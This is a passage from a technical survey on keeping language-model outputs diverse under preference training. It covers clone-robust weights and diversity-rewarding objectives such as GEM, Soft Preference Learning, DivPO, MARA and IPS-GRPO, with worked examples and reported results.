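A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to the ones about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The highest-scoring topic changed from romance to art with the standard fit, but the average scores of the three original topics barely moved with the weighted fit.

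The Borda count explains the change. If the raters always followed their tastes, art would beat food 70% of the time, while romance would beat it only 40% of the time. A second food-like topic therefore raises art's average win rate from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers romance's from 0.53 to 0.50. The study shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but the researchers designed both the topics and the raters' tastes. They say the study doesn't show how common such clones are in practice.

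### Choosing a distance that registers style

The guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding which answers count as close. If an embedding captures topic but not layout, a list and a prose answer with the same content count as near-copies and share their weight. But raters who care about layout value them differently, so the proof's assumption fails. An embedding that also captures layout would place them farther apart.

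Even a perfect distance measure would not remove a majority preference, because the weights apply to answers, not to raters. Lists would keep their lead of 0.85.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the weights because answers that are very close together can get very different weights. In the square, the original and its near-copy had weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their alternative draws a ball of the same radius around every answer and divides each point of the covered space equally among the answers whose balls contain it. It then averages the weights over many radii. The balls around near-copies cover almost the same points, so near-copies get almost the same weight. This method also needs the developer to supply a suitable distance measure.

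Changing the voting rule doesn't fully solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in the raters' votes. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, but adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves a similar limit for three election methods that handle perfect clones correctly, including instant-runoff voting. With four or more candidates, removing a near-clone can change the winner under any of the three. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberative juries, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner.

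Delemazure measures similarity from the voters' rankings instead of the candidates' features. One of his measures is the share of voters who do not rank the two candidates next to each other. If this measure were applied to AI answers, layout would affect it whenever raters cared about layout. A rater who mainly wants lists would rank every list above every prose answer, which would usually separate the list and prose versions of the same content, while a rater who cared only about content would keep them together. But the measure requires each rater to rank several answers to the same prompt, so it can't be used on a dataset with one comparison per rater.

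## Training objectives that reward diversity

Reweighting and deduplication change how much each example counts. A developer can instead change the training objective to one whose best solution includes several kinds of answer. These objectives differ mainly in the mix of answers that a perfectly trained model would produce.

Suppose 70% of the demonstrations are lists, and raters choose lists over prose in 60% of comparisons but find both layouts good. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 would raise the share of lists to 99%. The table shows the share under four other objectives.

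| Aim | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| Proportions in the data | 70% |
| Proportions of human preference | 60% |
| Equal shares for all good answers | 50% |
| Shares proportional to reward | 50% if both layouts earn the same reward, more if lists earn more |

In these figures, each layout counts as a single answer. But each layout covers an enormous number of possible texts, which matters for several of the methods.

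### Fine-tuning losses that protect unlikely tokens

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already trains a model to match the proportions in the data. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that it suppresses reasonable alternatives during training. Each training step raises the score of the token the demonstrator wrote and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If the demonstrator wrote "I like coffee", the step also lowers the score of "tea".

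Their method, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), lowers the other tokens in proportion to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution:

w(a) = π(a)^(1/k) / Σ π(b)^(1/k)

Here π(a) is the model's probability for token a, and k is a setting between 0 and 1, with k = 1 giving ordinary SFT. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the demonstrator used the third. With k = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, the weight on the first token rises from 0.40 to 0.46, and the weight on the fourth falls from 0.10 to 0.06. GEM therefore takes more probability from the most likely token than SFT does, and less from unlikely tokens.

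Training settles when the weights w, rather than the model's own probabilities, match the data. The model's probabilities are then proportional to the data's proportions raised to the power k, so a 70:30 split becomes 64:36. With unlimited data, sampling an ordinary model at a temperature of 1.43 would give the same result. The flattening also makes rare mistakes more common. If 1% of demonstrators make an error and the rest all give the same answer, the model makes the error 3.9% of the time.

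Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from GPT-4 and other models. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of their unpredictability, was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with ordinary SFT. Two common ways to reduce overfitting gave entropies of 0.41 and 0.43. Single answers were about equally good, with 32.6% of programs passing their tests for GEM and 32.7% for ordinary SFT. With 100 attempts per problem, GEM solved 82.5% and ordinary SFT 75.5%. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than ordinary SFT's.

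Klypa and Cherednichenko propose another loss, TOFU (tempered focal loss). It builds on the focal loss, which is widely used in computer vision for unbalanced data. The focal loss multiplies the usual loss on a token by (1 − π)^γ, where π is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so tokens it already predicts well count for little. When lists make up 70% of a dataset and γ = 1, a model minimizes the focal loss by producing lists about 62% of the time, so this loss also favors a flatter mix than the data contain.

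Whether such losses are needed depends on the amount of data. Skobelev and colleagues found that plain SFT approaches the data's diversity when it has enough examples. GEM's flattening may offset a model's excessive repetition when examples are few, but the flattening remains when they are plentiful. On the 70:30 data, a perfectly trained GEM model would have a collision ratio of 0.93, meaning its output would be slightly more varied than the demonstrators'. Li and colleagues compared GEM with ordinary SFT, so the higher entropy they found for GEM could mean that it came closer to the data's variety or overshot it.

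GEM also offers limited protection when each prompt has only one recorded answer. The proportions for that prompt are 100:0, and raising them to a power changes nothing. GEM only slows the memorisation. When the model gives the recorded token 90% of the time and one alternative 10%, GEM reduces the push against the alternative from 0.10 to 0.04. The final mix therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

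### Matching the raters' proportions

In preference training, Xiao and colleagues started from the result they wanted, a policy proportional to exp(r). For two answers, this gives each the share of comparisons that it wins. They then asked what extra term R(π) in the objective would make that policy the best one. The conditions for a maximum lead to a differential equation:

πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

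Its solution is −log π, plus terms that don't affect the best policy. The new objective is therefore

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the objective rewards both high scores and variety. It no longer includes the reference policy, so if raters choose lists 60% of the time, the best policy writes lists 60% of the time, whether it started at 70% or 99%. This match holds only if the entropy term has a weight of exactly 1.

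Without the reference policy, nothing kept the text readable. After this training, the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Its vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Even if each meaningless string scored 50 points lower than a good answer, the meaningless strings together would get nearly all the probability.

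Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of answers and the reward model's predictions for those pairs. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A value of 1.57 is still far from a match, since a model would get the same value by always choosing an answer that only 21% of raters prefer.

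### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference policy but reduce its influence. The KL penalty has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the policy writes text that the reference policy would find unlikely, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the strength β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own strength, α, and the best policy becomes

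π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

With β fixed at 0.1, the share of lists in the example is 99% at α = 0.1, 92% at α = 0.2 and 62% at α = 1. The last figure is close to the raters' 60%, and the reference policy causes the remaining difference.

Raising α is like raising the temperature, but for whole answers instead of tokens. It makes their probabilities more equal without changing which answer is most likely. In tests, a high token temperature soon produced nonsense.

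Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's comparison data and measured three kinds of quality and three kinds of diversity. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature. It also beat DPO with three other sampling methods in six of the nine. Quality still fell as diversity rose, and the method worked best well short of full proportional representation. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason, since giving extra weight to the majority filters out random errors.

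The same trade-off appeared in mathematics, with 128 samples per problem. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since variety wastes attempts when the usual approach works. Variety helps when that approach fails, and on the hardest school maths problems the diversity-rewarding method solved 10% more than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a higher temperature.

### Choosing rare good answers for the comparisons

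*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO objective but changes which answers it compares. The method samples many answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and forms one pool of answers near the top score and another near the bottom. It then contrasts the most unusual answer in the top pool with the most typical one in the bottom pool, whereas ordinary DPO would contrast the best answer with the worst.

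If scores run from 0 to 10 and each pool covers 30% of that range, answers above 7 count as good and answers below 3 as poor. When most answers are lists, the chosen answer will tend to be a good one in prose and the rejected answer a poor list. The stated goal is to make all high-scoring answers similarly probable, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. If the developer selects all the pairs before training, training can keep favoring prose even after it has become common. Selecting new pairs during training can correct this.

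In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Diversity was the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted answers, averaged over the three fields.

| Method | Diversity | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, pairs selected in advance | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, pairs selected in advance | 45.0% | 98.7% |
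| DPO, pairs selected during training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, pairs selected during training | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Both DivPO rows measure rarity by how often words appear in the sampled answers. A reward model's quality scores hardly differed between the methods.

The trade-off between variety and quality was greater when the model suggested five words for a story with a given title. DivPO with 30% pools produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. When another model turned the words into full stories, widening the pools from 30% to 50% increased variety further and lowered quality again.

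### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

GX-Chen and colleagues derive a reward that gives all good answers equal shares. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them.
2. Set a threshold τ for a good answer.
3. Among the good answers, find the one with the highest probability under the reference policy and call it z.
4. Give every good answer y the reward r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
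5. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

The bonus exactly cancels the reference policy's preference among good answers, so every good answer has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), in the formula for the best policy. If z is a list and the reference policy gives a prose answer a 30% share, the prose answer gets a bonus of 0.085 at β = 0.1, and the best policy splits 50:50 between the two. Differences in score above the threshold no longer affect the best policy either.

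The threshold therefore has a large effect. In the opening example, lists score 0.41 higher than prose. A threshold just below the score for prose gives lists 50%, while one just above it leaves prose without a bonus and gives lists 99%. GX-Chen and colleagues recommend a fixed threshold when the range of rewards is known. For open-ended questions, they used an upper percentile of the sampled scores. This method can exclude a good style just because others score slightly higher.

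When asked to answer 1 or 2 at random, many models trained with MARA avoided the usual collapse and gave the two numbers almost equally often. On open-ended questions, MARA increased variety of wording from 0.413 before training to 0.543, more than either ordinary method did, and scored higher than both on a reward model not used in training. But variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.186, slightly lower than with the ordinary methods, and the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed (4.14 against 4.01).

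The researchers also used MARA to design drug molecules. In one of two tasks, it found an average of 6,834 different molecules above the lower of two score thresholds, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established method. MARA found 59 broadly different structures and REINVENT found 67, though the uncertainty was large. In both applications, MARA produced more distinct outputs but not clearly more kinds of output.

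Its target helps explain this, because it divides probability equally among individual answers rather than among styles. If there are ten times as many good lists as good prose answers, lists get 91% of the probability. Longer answers also gain, because there are more of them and each is less likely. If every extra token halves an answer's probability, 20 more tokens add 1.39 to the reward at β = 0.1, which is over three times the raters' preference for lists.

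### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues give equal treatment to outcomes that the developer has defined. Their method, IPS-GRPO, changes one step of GRPO. It counts how often each outcome appears in a group of answers and divides each answer's reward by that share:

r̃(o) = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

Here o is the outcome, p̂(o) is its share of the group, and ε limits how much the division can raise a rare outcome's reward. If a group of 16 correct answers has 11 lists and five prose answers, each list gets a reward of 16/11, or about 1.45, and each prose answer gets 16/5, or 3.2. The average reward is 2, so the update makes prose more likely. With eight of each, all the rewards are equal and the update stops.

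More generally, in a simplified model without the limit ε, the adjustable number zᵢ behind outcome i's probability changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ

The rate is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/Σ rₖ, so each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. This works well with a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but less well with Bradley–Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary. If lists score 1.41 and the alternative scores 1, lists get a 59% share, but subtracting 1 from both scores raises that share to 100%. The proof also requires non-negative rewards.

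IPS-GRPO is the corrected reward that raised coverage of valid solutions in the earlier puzzle experiments. FlowRL, an existing method that also aims for a distribution of outcomes, covered even fewer solutions than GRPO on two of the three puzzle types. On a grid with several equally rewarded regions, IPS-GRPO reached all of them, while GRPO and FlowRL concentrated on one.

The method was sensitive to its settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles with ε = 0.2, coverage was 18% with groups of four, 44% with 16, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64. A small group gives a poor estimate of frequency, and a large one can contain very rare outcomes with extreme rewards. The limit prevents these extremes, but at ε = 0.2 the correction doesn't distinguish an outcome with a 15% share from one with a 1% share.

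IPS-GRPO also did better than REINVENT on the molecule tasks, but its gains can't be compared directly with MARA's. On the ALL-AMIDE task, REINVENT found an average of one molecule above the lower threshold in Sinha and colleagues' study and 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues' study. This is partly because Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations.

### Changing the divergence

A further group of methods replaces the usual KL divergence. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's own, so it charges the policy heavily for almost never writing something that the reference policy often wrote. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under this penalty:

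π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The number Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal rewards, both the forward penalty and the usual one preserve the 70:30 split. In the opening example at β = 0.1, lists have a 94% share under the forward penalty, compared with 99% under the usual one. At β = 0.01, prose has a 0.7% share instead of practically none. The forward penalty therefore slows the loss of a lower-scoring style but doesn't prevent it.

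Training on automatically checked problems often improves accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for alternative divergences in such training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes mode collapse to the usual divergence, which it describes as reinforcing the first successful answer found. It presents DMPO, which builds a target distribution over a group of sampled answers and trains the policy towards it with an approximation of the forward divergence.

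GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the general form of this explanation. If a model is flexible enough to represent the target exactly, minimising either divergence leads to the same distribution, so the choice of target matters more than the choice of divergence. Their results fit this view. Combining MARA with a forward penalty gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, the highest in the study, but its score for variety of meaning was 0.193, no higher than with GRPO.

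Methods that learn from sampled answers also need the rare style to appear in the samples, because they can't reinforce an answer that was never sampled. If the policy writes prose 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no prose 85% of the time.

### Deciding what counts as different

Every method depends on a definition of difference. GEM works on tokens, while preference matching, Soft Preference Learning and MARA treat any two different strings as different answers. A model can satisfy those definitions by changing words inside the same bulleted layout. DivPO lets the developer choose the measure, which affects the results. In the five-word task, choosing answers to which the model assigned low probability increased the number of different words by 35.1% over the untrained model. Asking another language model to pick the most and least diverse answers increased it by only 2%. All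 of these answers were still lists of five words because the prompt required that format.

IPS-GRPO requires labelled outcomes, which lets a developer target layout directly, but it preserves only the labelled differences. On the earlier grid with two destinations, the policy kept reaching both but settled on a few of the many paths to each. If the labels were "list" and "prose", a model could write half its answers in prose and still open all of them with the same sentence.

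The result also depends on the number of labels. If the labels are prose and lists, equal shares give each half. If a developer splits prose into short and long answers, the share for lists falls to a third, even though users' preferences haven't changed. Near-copies distort reward models in a similar way.

Equal shares may be the wrong target even when the labels are sensible. A set of invented people with equal numbers of nurses and lighthouse keepers is diverse but doesn't resemble a real population. A manual whose pages alternate between lists and prose is harder to use than one that keeps to either. A better target would be the proportions in a suitable dataset for the invented people, and one fixed convention for the manual.

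These objectives also reproduce the reward model's errors in judging whether a response follows a request. In the earlier example, an unwanted list scored 0.35 higher than the prose a user had requested. Any MARA threshold low enough to accept the prose also accepts the list, so half the users who asked for prose would get a list. Preference matching would give lists to 59% of them. Ordinary RLHF with β = 1 would give lists to only 7%, because it stays close to an SFT model that already followed most requests.
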